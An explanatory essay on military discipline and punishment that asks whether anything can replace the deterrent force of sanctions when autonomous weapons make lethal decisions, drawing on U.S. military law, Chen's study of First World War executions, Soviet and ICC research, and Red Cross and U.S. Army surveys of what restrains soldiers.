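# Military discipline and the threat of punishment: can anything replace them when a machine does the fighting?

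## What military discipline does, and why a machine falls outside it

Military discipline is the system of orders, training, supervision and sanctions that makes members of an armed force act as their superiors and the law require. Military justice is the part that punishes, and ranges from small penalties a commander can impose directly to trial by court-martial, a military criminal court. States can give soldiers weapons and considerable freedom to decide when to fire them partly because a soldier who abuses that freedom risks punishment.

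An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It takes over some of the soldier's decisions, but punishment seems to pose no threat to it. How much that matters depends on what discipline does for soldiers.

### The ladder of sanctions

In the United States, for example, a single federal statute, the Uniform Code of Military Justice, sets out most of the escalating measures used to discipline soldiers. The mildest measures do not count as punishment. Under the Department of Defense's *Nonjudicial Punishment Procedure*, a commander may counsel, criticise or reprimand a soldier, order extra instruction or withdraw privileges, even over conduct that breaks no law. If these measures are not enough and the offence is minor, the commander can impose nonjudicial punishment, which soldiers usually call Article 15 after the provision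 that authorises it. An offence is ordinarily minor if no military court could punish it with a dishonourable discharge or more than a year's confinement. Most of the rules of evidence do not apply to nonjudicial punishment, and the law professor Rosenblatt (2025), in *Discipline and Punishment*, describes the officer as judge, jury and prosecutor at once. A soldier can refuse nonjudicial punishment and demand a court-martial, though sailors and others aboard a ship generally cannot.

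Above Article 15 come three grades of court-martial, whose limits stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*.

| Rung | Who decides | Heaviest penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective measures | Commander | Reprimand, extra instruction, loss of privileges |
| Article 15 (enlisted soldier, punished by a major or above) | Commander | 30 days' correctional custody, half of one month's pay for two months, reduction in rank, 45 days' extra duty, 60 days' restriction to set limits |
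| Summary court-martial (enlisted only) | One officer | One month's confinement, two-thirds of one month's pay; no criminal conviction |
| Special court-martial | Military judge, with or without a panel | One year's confinement, two-thirds of pay for a year, bad-conduct discharge |
| General court-martial | Military judge, with or without a panel | Any punishment the code does not forbid, including death where it specifically authorises death |

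According to Rosenblatt, cases at the lowest level, under Article 15, recently outnumbered courts-martial by more than twenty to one. The punishment an American soldier is most likely to face is therefore a loss of pay or rank. General courts-martial, the highest level, can also try people under the law of war, under Article 18 of the U.S. Code, so the same system that fines a soldier for turning up late can try him for killing a prisoner.

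### What punishment is for

Punishment has four classic functions. Deterrence restrains people by making them expect a sanction; general deterrence works on onlookers and specific deterrence on the offender. Retribution punishes the offender because he deserves it, whatever the effect on later conduct. Rehabilitation aims to change him so that he will not want to reoffend. Incapacitation makes him unable to repeat the act, most simply by locking him up.

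American military law recognizes all four purposes of punishment. Under Article 56 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial choosing a sentence must consider the need for just punishment, adequate deterrence, rehabilitation and protecting others from further crimes by the accused. It must also consider the need to maintain good order and discipline, an aim with no civilian counterpart. One penalty can serve several of these aims, but suspending a penalty is almost purely specific deterrence. The Department of Defense advises commanders to consider suspending Article 15 penalties, particularly for first offenders, because a suspended penalty gives the offender a reason to behave.

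Incapacitation is the only purpose of punishment that clearly applies to a machine, since someone can switch the machine off. Retraining or repairing it looks something like rehabilitation. Retribution and deterrence are much harder to apply, because they seem to need an offender who can deserve punishment and lose something by it.

Punishment also comes only after a violation. Rosenblatt distinguishes armed forces' duty to suppress violations before they happen from their duty to hold people accountable for serious breaches afterwards. Both duties arise under the law of armed conflict (the rules that limit how war is fought, also called international humanitarian law), and both appear in Article 87(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A commander who knows that subordinates are about to commit a breach must take steps to prevent it, and if they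 have already committed one, must start disciplinary or penal action where appropriate.

The official commentary on the Protocol illustrates prevention with a sergeant who restrains a soldier about to kill a wounded enemy. Rosenblatt thinks leaders should have stepped in earlier, to deal with the lies, small acts of disobedience and disrespect towards civilians that led up to that moment, since unchecked minor misconduct can grow into war crimes. He bases this on the commentary, not on crime figures, so it is more a reasonable theory than a finding. His distinction matters for machines because it can be possible to fulfil one of the two duties without the other. An engineer may be able to prevent a machine from attacking a hospital, but blaming the machine after an attack would achieve little.

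### When a threat deters

The simplest model of deterrence fits in one line. A person refrains from an act when

*p* × *S* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of sanction as that person perceives it, *S* is how bad the sanction would be for him, and *G* is what he expects to gain from the act. Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that the gain is worth 5 and the sanction would cost 100. A soldier who puts his chance of punishment at 4% faces an expected loss of 4, which is less than 5, and the threat fails. At 6% the expected loss is 6 and the threat works. The tipping point is *G* divided by *S*, here 5%.

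Deterrence depends on how likely and how severe soldiers expect punishment to be. A court that convicts every offender therefore deters nobody who has not heard of it, and the sanction soldiers expect may be far below the statutory maximum. Rosenblatt quotes a 2006 Human Rights Watch publication on detainee abuse in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo Bay. Its researchers found more than seventy instances in which commanders had evidence that supported prosecution but chose nonjudicial punishment or an administrative measure instead. If soldiers come to expect these milder measures, and the severity of the expected sanction falls from 100 to 10, the tipping point in the example rises from 5% to 50%.

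The model also assumes that the soldier is calculating, which is hard to do in combat. Corn (2015) writes in *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of "responsibility" in responsible command* that the threat of prosecution "will likely provide little or no deterrence" in extreme situations, because a soldier may put his immediate interests ahead of a future sanction. Corn, once the US Army's senior law-of-war adviser, offers this as a professional judgement, not a measurement. In terms of the formula, the gain from breaking the law has risen sharply. If a soldier believes that an unlawful shot will save his life, and values that at 200, a sanction of 100 cannot stop him even if he is certain to receive it.

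### What could "severity" mean for a machine?

Every punishment on the American ladder is a loss to the soldier who receives it. Forfeited pay hurts because he wanted the money, and confinement hurts because he wanted to be elsewhere. *S* therefore measures how much a punishment damages the soldier's interests, as he sees them.

A weapon with no interests of its own has no *S* in this sense. A court could order the software deleted, but this would not harm the software, just as scrapping a truck does not harm the truck. Such a machine has nothing to gain either, so the inequality does not apply to it at all. Setting *S* to zero seems wrong because it would treat the machine like a soldier so reckless that no penalty deters him. That soldier still has a *G*, such as revenge, loot or survival, which outweighs any threat. Fear of punishment cannot restrain the machine, but the machine also lacks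 some of the temptations that made armies need that restraint. Its unlawful attacks would have other causes, such as a misread sensor, a bad instruction or a situation its designers never imagined.

Engineers can penalise an outcome numerically while training a system, which will then tend to avoid that outcome. It is debatable whether this penalty is a sanction or only a tool for shaping behaviour. The philosopher Robert Sparrow rests much of his case against autonomous weapons on the claim that nobody can punish a machine.

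### The law relies on discipline

Article 43 of Additional Protocol I makes discipline part of the definition of armed forces. They must be under a command responsible for the conduct of its subordinates and have an internal disciplinary system that "shall enforce compliance with the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict". Rosenblatt notes that the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 had only implied such a requirement, through a general duty to suppress violations. Although the United States has signed the Protocol without ratifying it, the ladder described above is plainly the kind of system Article 43 requires.

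Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, explains why the law cares how an army runs itself by arguing that soldiers are already autonomous weapons. They reason for themselves, no training can cover everything they will meet, and nobody can be wholly confident that they will obey the law. States may still lawfully send them to fight because the law presumes that responsible command will frame their judgement. Responsible command is the legal requirement that fighters serve under a superior who answers for their conduct and who, in some circumstances, faces criminal liability for their crimes.

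On this account, a commander keeps shaping a soldier long after basic training, through further instruction, supervision and the example he sets in the unit. He has no comparable influence over a truly autonomous weapon, so when he launches it he has to trust that it was prepared properly. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier sent straight from initial training into battle, but says even this comparison is too generous, because the new soldier starts to absorb the unit's habits on the day he arrives.

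None of this puts an autonomous weapon in breach of Article 43, which governs armed forces, groups and units made up of people. Weapons fall under a separate duty of legal review before an army fields them. Armies have not needed to discipline rifles because they could discipline the soldiers who aimed them. An autonomous weapon creates a gap when it makes the choice a soldier used to make, because the disciplinary system still applies only to the people around it.

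### Discipline works in two directions

Discipline is used to make people fight as well as to restrain crime, and making them fight was perhaps its first use. In the U.S. Code (2011), Article 90 allowed the death penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command in time of war. Article 99, which FindLaw's *Misbehavior before the enemy* reproduces, allows it for a soldier who wilfully fails to do his utmost to engage enemy forces he has a duty to engage.

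The word "lawful" is meant to keep the two directions from conflicting. A soldier who refuses an order to shoot prisoners has disobeyed no lawful command. But he must judge on the spot whether the order is lawful, and American military law presumes that it is, so he disobeys at his own risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he sees a 30% chance of punishment if he refuses and a 2% chance if he shoots, and that either punishment has a severity of 100. By the formula, the expected punishment is 30 for refusing and 2 for shooting, so fear of punishment pushes him towards the crime.

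Obedience alone is therefore a poor measure of whether discipline keeps soldiers within the law. Corn points to the Japanese forces that captured Nanking and to German units that murdered thousands of prisoners in the Second World War. If discipline meant only unquestioning obedience, he argues, these would count as model units. He wants the word to mean both readiness to face mortal danger under orders and commitment to the legal limits on force, and he makes the commander responsible for instilling both.

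Threats of punishment will neither deter a machine from carrying out an unlawful attack nor frighten it into one. But when soldiers are ordered to commit a crime, one of them may refuse despite the risk. Whether a machine carries out such an order depends on the limits its designers built into it.

### The argument in three premises

The case for treating a machine differently from a soldier can now be put precisely:

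1. Fear of sanction restrains soldiers from unlawful violence.
2. Nobody can restrain a machine by fear of sanction.
3. Nothing else does the same work.

If all three hold, an army that hands lethal decisions to a machine gives up a safeguard that it keeps when a soldier makes them. The argument fails if any of the three is false.

Most people assume that fear of punishment restrains soldiers, but military lawyers are less sure. John Cooke, a US Army brigadier general whom Rosenblatt quotes, held that the coercive power of the law secures only the minimum, by making the lazy, the indifferent and the cowardly do what the battlefield specifically requires. Cooke was writing about the will to fight, so his remark bears only indirectly on restraint, whereas Corn's doubt about extreme situations bears on it directly. Corn proposes building legal compliance into the training for each battle task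 until it becomes almost automatic. If that works, some of the restraint in human soldiers does not come from fear.

The claim about machines seems the least likely of the three to be wrong, at least for weapons without interests. It would need reconsidering if a system could in some relevant sense have something to lose.

Most of the practical dispute is about what could substitute for discipline. Corn would move the decisive effort to the weapon's development and procurement, which he compares to a soldier's initial training, and would have armies field it only once they can show that it complies with the law at least as reliably as a well-trained soldier. Two existing weapons that nobody can discipline give this some support. Many states have banned anti-personnel landmines because they cannot tell a soldier from a child, but the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends US warships against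 missiles, has caused no similar outcry. Corn attributes the difference to setting, because a fast, low-flying object closing on a warship at sea is very rarely anything but an attack. The safeguard is the navy's choice of where to use the gun, and it would be much less effective in a town.

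## Historical records: did harsh punishment change what soldiers did?

If fear of punishment restrains soldiers, the records of armies that punished harshly should show it. The British Army of the First World War is an unusually good test because it relied on the death penalty and recorded who went missing, who stood trial and who was shot. From these records, the economist Daniel Chen concluded in *The deterrent effect of the death penalty?* (2025) that executions did not strongly deter later desertions, and that desertion rose in a unit after an Irish soldier was executed. His 2016 working paper, *The Deterrent Effect of the Death Penalty*, presents the data and estimates in detail.

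### An army that relied on the firing squad

Military courts passed 3,342 death sentences on soldiers under British command between August 1914 and September 1923. Of these, 2,005 were for desertion, 449 for sleeping at post, 213 for cowardice, 120 for disobedience and 118 for murder. Senior officers thought the death penalty indispensable because the army had lost branding and public flogging as punishments in the previous half-century. Sir Neville Macready, a former Adjutant-General, said that anyone who abolished it "might as well abolish the army".

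Yet the army shot only about 12% of the men it condemned. The trial court had at least three officers, who all had to agree on a death sentence. The condemned man's superiors then gave their opinions, and the commander-in-chief confirmed or commuted the sentence, normally within two weeks. A spared man usually went back to the trenches, with a prison term or hard labour to serve after the war. Commanders did not want to waste men who could still fight, and they were wary of anger at home.

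The army publicised executions but not commutations, so soldiers at the front heard about deserters who were shot and almost never about those who were spared. Officers read the verdict to as many of the condemned man's unit as they could assemble, and a firing squad, often from his own battalion, shot him. Members of the court swore not to reveal a sentence before it was final, and the government published no figures until after the war.

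### Why near-random mercy makes a measurement possible

Counting desertions in the units with the most executions would be misleading. Commanders may have made examples of men where discipline was already poor, in which case those units would show more desertion even if every execution deterred somebody. Chen's comparison avoids this problem in four steps:

1. He looks only at divisions, formations of about 18,000 men, in which a court had condemned someone to death. Whatever leads to a death sentence is then present on both sides of the comparison.
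2. The commander-in-chief has one condemned man shot and spares another. If his choice has nothing to do with the state of the division, divisions with an execution and divisions with a commutation should on average be alike in everything else.
3. Soldiers hear of the execution but not of the commutation. The divisions with a commutation therefore show what would have happened without an execution.
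4. Chen counts the days until the next recorded absence. If executions deter, the wait should be longer after an execution than after a commutation.

The comparison depends mostly on the second step. Reviewing officers were supposed to consider the state of discipline in the man's unit, which would bias the comparison if it affected who was executed. Chen therefore checked whether the decision to execute could be predicted from the man's age or Irish surname, the unit's recent casualties, trials and death sentences, or the identity of its senior officers. Almost none of these predicted it, and the order of executions and commutations within a unit looked random. Execution rates did differ between divisions and fell as the war went on, so he compared cases within a division and allowed for the year. The spared men's files no longer exist, so the tests cannot rule out that something in them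 influenced the commander-in-chief.

The data on absences come from three sets of records: lists of wanted men in the war diaries of the military police, a supplement to the weekly *Police Gazette*, and handwritten registers of about 144,600 trials. All three have gaps, but these should affect both sides of the comparison equally.

### What happened after an execution

The evidence that executions in general deterred absence is weak. It appears mainly when Chen adds up the effects of all earlier executions in a division and assumes that each effect takes a month or more to halve. Executing a soldier instead of commuting his sentence then lowers the hazard of absence (the chance on any given day that the next absence occurs) by 10–15%. Chen also ran the analysis backwards in time to see whether executions seemed to influence absences that had already happened. This and other checks made him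 cautious about the 10–15% figure.

In all three sets of records, executions did seem to deter soldiers in the New Army, the wartime divisions that had seen less battle than the regulars. But Chen tried many subgroups, and at least one is likely to show an effect by chance.

A further weakness is that nobody knows exactly when each commutation was decided, so Chen had to assume a date before he could count the days that followed. His slides, *Deter or Spur?*, give war-diary estimates under different assumptions, where a negative number means deterrence. If commutations came 14 days after trial, the basic estimate for an execution is −0.42, but the standard error is 0.74, so the true effect could easily be zero. If they came on the day of the trial, the estimate is +0.72, which would mean that executions encouraged absence. For men shot for desertion, the same two assumptions give about −0.42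 and +0.07.

The Irish result is more consistent. Chen identified Irish soldiers from a list of 426 surnames. This method inevitably misclassifies some men, but such errors would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

| Record of absences | Usable material | Hazard of absence after an Irish execution |
|---|---|---|
| War diaries | 676 matches, mostly July 1916 to June 1917 | Three times as high |
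| *Police Gazette* | 1,319 matches, whole war | 50% higher |
| Trial registers | 45,824 matches, whole war | Twice as high |

The median wait for the next absence was about two weeks, so tripling the hazard cuts it to roughly five days. After the execution of an Irish soldier, 19% of the next absences were by Irish soldiers, compared with 11% after the execution of a British soldier. After a commutation, the figure was 13% whether the spared man was British or Irish, which supports Chen's assumption that soldiers did not hear about commutations.

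The direction of the largest effect is more believable than its size, because the effect comes from the sparsest records and from few Irish executions. Chen's sample has 466 death sentences for Irish soldiers, and at the overall execution rate of 12%, only about 55 of those men would have been shot.

Chen's description of the results has changed slightly over time. Chen (2012), under the same title, reported "limited evidence" of deterrence and added that executing men for offences other than desertion also increased absences, a claim missing from his later abstracts. The 2020 revision of Chen (2016) reports "some limited evidence", and the published article reports no strong deterrence. An effect of 10–15% that appears in some models and fades under checks fits any of these descriptions. Every version includes the finding about Irish executions.

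### Why an execution might backfire

Chen's explanation is legitimacy, meaning how far soldiers accept that those who command and punish them have the right to do so. In the slides he puts it as a formula. Slightly simplified, a soldier stays if

*v* + *θ* + *R* > *B* − *C*.

Here *v* is the soldier's own sense of duty, *θ* is the value he sees in the cause, and *R* is the respect he keeps by staying. On the other side, *B* is what he gains by leaving and *C* is the punishment he expects. The simple model of deterrence includes only *B* and *C*, so an execution can only make him more likely to stay, because it raises *C*. In Chen's model an execution can also lower *θ*, and if *θ* falls by more than *C* rises, he becomes more likely to leave.

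Suppose, with invented numbers, that deserting is worth 10 to a British soldier and to an Irish soldier, and that the punishment each expects offsets 6 of that. Each stays only if his other reasons to stay are worth more than 4, and both have reasons worth 5. An execution raises the expected punishment to 7, so reasons worth more than 3 are now enough. The British soldier's reasons are still worth 5, and he stays. The Irish soldier decides that this army does not deserve his service, so his reasons drop to 2 and he deserts.

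There is reason to think Irish soldiers reacted this way. British commanders had described the Irish as an inferior race, and Irish soldiers believed that the high command discriminated against them. But once condemned, they were no more likely than others to be shot. In Chen's 2012 figures, they received 19% of death sentences and made up 17% of those executed. If legitimacy is the explanation, a belief that punishment is unfair can do harm even when the final decision is even-handed.

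An Irish execution might instead have made desertion seem more common among the Irish, and so less shameful. This explanation fits less well with Chen's finding that executions of Irish soldiers increased absences whatever the crime. But he infers legitimacy from who left and when, and did not directly measure what the soldiers thought of their commanders. The slides also report, without figures, that the Easter Rising of 1916 had no effect, although one might expect a rebellion in Ireland against British rule to increase Irish resentment.

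### One more execution is not the whole threat

Chen measures the effect of an additional execution in an army where every recruit already knew he could be shot for deserting. Soldiers may have learned little from it. The argument about machines depends on the effect of the whole threat, because no part of that threat would apply to a machine.

The overall threat to deserters was serious. The army caught at least 80% of them, most within two weeks. Chen calculated that a deserter had about a 3.3% risk of execution, while a soldier who stayed had about a 0.5% chance of dying in any given month. Soldiers who did not know how many sentences were commuted would have thought the risk of execution was even higher.

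Only about 1% of British soldiers deserted. In the American Civil War, 14% of the Union army deserted, and the authorities caught only 40% of them and rarely executed those they caught. Australian troops, who were legally exempt from the death penalty, had the highest rate of absence in the First World War. The British Army could no longer execute deserters in the Second World War, and by 1942 so many soldiers had deserted that it wanted the death penalty restored.

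These comparisons suggest that the threat of punishment as a whole kept some men at their posts. They are much weaker evidence than Chen's main analysis, because the armies differed in many other ways, including how easily a deserter could hide. Even if punishment explains the low British rate, near-certain arrest may have mattered more than the risk of execution.

### Repression and the Red Army

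Evidence from the Soviet Union suggests that coercion had more effect there. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2024) used more than 100 million declassified Red Army personnel records from the Second World War to compare soldiers from places that had suffered heavily from Stalin's repression before the war with soldiers from places that had suffered less. Men from the harder-hit places were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they won fewer decorations for personal bravery. The researchers interpret this as evidence that repression made soldiers more obedient but reduced their initiative, and that it increased the war's death toll.

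The Soviet result is compatible with Chen's. A soldier who grew up amid mass arrests had learned over years what the state did to people who displeased it, whereas a single execution in a British division was one death among many in the war. The Soviet result is closer to the effect of living under a threat, which Chen's method leaves out. But the threat came from the state as a whole and reached civilians, including soldiers' families, so the result is weak evidence about military justice in particular. Places that suffered more repression may also have differed in other ways that affected how their men fought. Rozenas and colleagues used several statistical strategies to deal with this, but they had nothing as close to random assignment as the British commutations.

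Lyall and Zhukov (2025) point out that nearly all empirical work on coercion and combat concerns what states did to people before the fighting began, so there is less research on punishment during a war. They cite Lyall's earlier finding that states whose ethnic minorities had suffered more discrimination before a war did worse in battle. This finding is broadly what Chen's explanation would predict, but it comes from comparing whole countries and cannot isolate the effect of punishment.

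### Deserters and civilians

Chen and the Soviet study measure whether men stayed and fought, not whether they spared civilians. Soldiers who obey in this way can commit more crimes against civilians or fewer.

The British army used the threat of death overwhelmingly to keep men fighting. Desertion, sleeping at post, cowardice and disobedience made up about 83% of its death sentences. On paper, the threat also covered crimes against civilians. In February 1915 General Smith-Dorrien reminded his troops that death was the usual penalty on active service for several offences, including leaving one's post and violence to inhabitants.

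Even when the penalties are identical, a soldier who kills a civilian has much less reason to expect punishment than one who deserts. A deserter is missing at the next roll call, his absence weakens his commander's unit, and military police are already looking for men like him. A soldier who kills a civilian may be back with his unit an hour later. The witnesses may be his friends or the victim's family, and his commander may prefer not to know. The weak effect of executions on desertion therefore gives no grounds for optimism about deterring crimes against civilians, but it does not prove that the threat of prosecution would fail there. A deserter may believe he is saving his life, while a soldier who loots a house or beats a prisoner often has much less to gain, so a smaller threat could be enough to stop him.

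### Does prosecution reduce the killing of civilians?

The quantitative work closest to this question is about the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Scholars disagree about whether such courts prevent atrocities. Dancy (2024) reviews the debate and finds that some expect partial deterrence, some expect none, and some think prosecution may increase violence.

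In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) studied the intentional killing of civilians in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2011. According to the *Research Spotlight* from Harvard's Weatherhead Center, they followed about 100 countries with a history of civil war and tested whether killings fell when countries ratified the court's treaty or reformed their national laws, or when the court itself acted. They concluded that the court can deter some governments, and those rebel groups that seek legitimacy. These rebels want others to accept them as rightful, which is a different sense of legitimacy from the one in Chen's work, where Irish soldiers doubted that their commanders were rightful.

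An earlier version of the research put the average reduction in killings by states that ratified the treaty at 60%. Critics argued in *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later*, carried by openDemocracy and OpenGlobalRights, that the true effect, if there was one, was far smaller. Their main objection is that states may join the court after a political transition, when they have already changed course. Suppose a dictatorship kills 100 civilians a year, and the elected government that replaces it kills 40 and ratifies the treaty. Killings fall by 60% around the time of ratification, even if the court deterred nobody. The critics allow that membership might help keep such a government from sliding back, a smaller benefit than deterrence.

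Governments choose whether to ratify, so those that do differ from those that do not in other ways. Statistical controls can reduce these differences but cannot guarantee removing them. Chen avoided this problem because the British commutations fell on divisions more or less by chance.

Jo and Simmons also studied governments and rebel groups, whose leaders can weigh the risk of prosecution over months. A private at a checkpoint has seconds to decide, and he is far more likely to be punished by his own army than by a court in The Hague. If Jo and Simmons are right, the threat of prosecution can reduce the killing of civilians when it reaches organisations and their leaders, but we can't infer from this how much the threat of a court-martial restrains an individual soldier.

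To find that out, researchers would need something like Chen's lottery for crimes against civilians. They would have to compare similar units where similar offences were prosecuted in some cases and not in others, for reasons unrelated to the units, and reliably count what those units did to civilians afterwards. The count would be the hardest part, because armies take a daily roll of their own soldiers but nobody keeps a similar record of civilians.

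## Surveys and interviews: what soldiers say restrains them

Nothing like Chen's comparison exists for crimes against civilians, so the most direct way to learn what restrains soldiers is to ask them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has published two major studies that do this. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004) recommended orders and sanctions over appeals to values. Its successor, *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), gave more weight to comrades and to a soldier's sense of who he is.

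### The case for orders and sanctions

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004), in *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, reviewed earlier research and analysed a 1999 survey of some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. They also gave a questionnaire to about a hundred combatants and former combatants in each of four countries: Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia. They sent another to most of the Red Cross delegates whose job was to teach the law of war.

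People in very different countries agreed that war has limits and that armies must not attack civilians. They agreed less when asked specific questions, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who are helping the enemy. Many fighters excused violations by pointing to the enemy's crimes. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that a fighter can know the law, sincerely believe in it, and still break it in combat.

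They explain this by the fighter's place in a group and a hierarchy. He wants his comrades' esteem and accepts his superiors' account of what the situation requires, so responsibility seems to lie with the unit or the commander. They therefore reject the idea that he is "morally autonomous", and think the Red Cross should put less effort into persuading individuals. They think the most effective measures are training, strict orders and effective sanctions, including sanctions for offences less serious than war crimes. They also prefer rules to values, because a killing can be illegal even if the fighter has convinced himself that it was justified.

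This evidence supports discipline as a whole better than it supports fear of punishment. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard think combatants generally obey from internal motivation, and they count social sanctions, such as comrades' disapproval, alongside penal ones. They rely partly on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, even though there was no penalty for refusing. The questionnaires in the four countries covered what fighters knew, believed, intended and had experienced, but did not compare their behaviour with and without a threat of punishment. The recommendation on sanctions is therefore an inference from how groups and hierarchies work.

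### The case for comrades and identity

Terry and McQuinn revisited these conclusions in *The Roots of Restraint in War* in 2018. For their chapter on state armies, the political scientist Andrew Bell surveyed and interviewed 409 members of the Australian Army and 1,030 members of the Philippine Army.

One experiment asked soldiers to advise their commander on whether to attack an insurgency's top bomb-maker. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, the bomb-maker in the scenario is staying temporarily in a residential area of a medium-sized town. Killing him would make the region much safer, but civilians would probably die despite every precaution. Four groups of soldiers received the same scenario with different additional information.

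| Additional information | Australian soldiers' response |
|---|---|
| None | Most favoured the attack |
| The unit's legal officer thinks it would violate the law | Support fell |
| Most of the unit believes it is unethical | Support was close to neutral |
| Both | Support turned negative, most noticeably among officers |

Terry and McQuinn report these results as average support on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, without percentages. The averages show which way opinion moved but not how many soldiers changed their advice. The design also doesn't separate the effect of comrades' opinion from that of ethics, since a soldier might respond to the word "unethical" whoever used it.

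In another experiment, Bell varied the share of comrades (25%, 50% or 75%) who held an opinion about an operation that would cause heavy civilian casualties. Their opinions helped move soldiers towards restraint, but the effect tapered off above 50%. Terry and McQuinn infer that an army does not need to convince everyone in a unit, because half or fewer can make the rest more sensitive to civilian deaths.

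Neither experiment varied the threat of punishment, so the evidence on it comes from other survey answers and from interviews. In these, soldiers in both armies cared much more about punishment under their own domestic and military law than under international law. According to Terry and McQuinn, the threat of punishment under military law strongly influenced soldiers, particularly officers, but informal norms and "army values" influenced them more. Elsewhere they write only that values can be as powerful as the threat. They publish no percentages for this comparison either, so the weaker claim is safer.

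Army values are ideals an army teaches as part of what it means to belong. The Australian Army's were courage, initiative and teamwork until 2013, when it added respect after a series of sexual abuse scandals. Nobody court-martials a soldier merely for lacking initiative, but his career and standing depend on these values. The army wants him to see abuse as "not who we are" as well as against the rules. One Australian soldier said that after a fight "you need to be able to look at yourself in a mirror".

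Terry and McQuinn think restraint lasts longer when soldiers have internalised it in this way, especially in small units operating far from their commanders. This is plausible, because soldiers on patrol still care what they think of themselves, even though military police are usually not there to watch them. But Terry and McQuinn did not follow the same soldiers over time, so they did not measure how long either kind of restraint lasts.

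Francisco Gutiérrez Sanín and his team came closer to measuring actual conduct in Colombia. They combined a national database of victims with 115 interviews to compare two rebel groups, the FARC-EP and the ELN. Both groups made rape punishable by death and worked hard to reshape their members' identities, and both committed relatively little rape compared with the country's paramilitaries. The comparison doesn't show whether the threat of punishment or the effort to reshape identity mattered more. The FARC-EP had tighter discipline than the ELN, yet it committed seven times as many massacres of civilians, even allowing for its larger size. Its leaders ordered most of its violence.

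A shared cause may also restrain some abuses but not others. Ingannamorte argues from interviews with Russian and Ukrainian combatants that people who fight for a common cause, such as collective defence, are more likely to internalise norms against abuse. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, however, found that people more committed to one side tolerated more violations. Both findings could be true, because Ingannamorte studied opportunistic violence. A fighter who believes in his cause may refuse to loot a house but approve of shelling the village if he thinks it will help win the war.

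### What the two studies disagree about

Both studies give much of the same practical advice. Terry and McQuinn want armies to keep the law in their doctrine, training and disciplinary systems, and they found that this increases restraint. But they reject the 2004 advice to put legal norms ahead of the values behind them. They also argue that treating soldiers as morally dependent on their superiors is hard to reconcile with court rulings that deny soldiers the defence that they only followed orders. On this point they cite a longer critique by the legal scholar Dale Stephens in the December 2014 issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

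Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard had conceded part of this, writing that behaviour based on conviction lasts longer than behaviour under constraint. But they doubted that conviction would survive combat and group pressure. Terry and McQuinn reply, in effect, that soldiers can get that conviction from the group.

The choice of respondents may explain some of the difference. Many of the 2004 respondents had fought in civil wars, where both sides had reasons for revenge. The 2018 respondents were soldiers in two professional armies who answered hypothetical questions. Soldiers whose army has spent years promoting its values are likely to mention those values to a researcher, whether or not they would act on them under fire.

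The influence of comrades is the better supported half of the 2018 argument, partly because it can also be seen where it does harm. Australia held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in its armed forces between 1971 and 2009, yet new cases kept appearing. Formal rules and penalties evidently could not overcome what some units regarded as normal. Terry and McQuinn call informal norms a "double-edged sword" because the loyalty that restrains a soldier can also lead him to protect a comrade who has committed a crime.

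### Would a soldier report a comrade?

The US Army's 2006 survey of mental health among troops in Iraq, known as MHAT IV after the Mental Health Advisory Team that ran it, was the first in the series to include questions on battlefield ethics. The team received anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat, so the answers do not represent the whole force.

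In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) give the soldiers' answers alongside those from the following year's survey.

| Soldiers who reported the behaviour or agreed with the statement | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
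| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |
| Would report a unit member for stealing from a non-combatant | 38% | 34% |

The 2006 figure for willingness to report a killing or injury differs from the one in the press. *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (Morgan, 2007) gives 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines. Blank answers could explain the gap for soldiers. The 581 who agreed are 44% of all 1,320 soldiers, but they would be 55% if only about 1,056 had answered the question. The 44% figure would then count every soldier who skipped the question as unwilling to report.

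Attitudes towards Iraqis were also poor. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* reports that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. In each service, 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, according to figures published by the campaign group Human Rights First.

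These answers matter for deterrence because the threat of punishment depends on someone reporting the crime. Suppose three comrades see a soldier kill a civilian, and each has a 44% chance of reporting him. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report him would be 1 − 0.56³, or about 82%, which is high enough to worry most people. But members of a unit do not decide independently. If they share a rule that nobody informs on a comrade, all three may stay silent, and the chance falls close to zero. Peers can therefore weaken the threat of court-martial as well as restrain soldiers directly.

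### Does training change attitudes and conduct?

The surveys led an American general in Iraq to order ethics training for his soldiers, and Warner and colleagues studied its effects in one brigade of about 3,500. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who taught their own subordinates, until the training had reached everyone. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from films such as *Platoon* to start a discussion of looting, killing civilians and reporting violations.

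Before the training, 13.6% of the 397 soldiers surveyed said they had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property. Three months after it, 5.0% of a new sample of 421 said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

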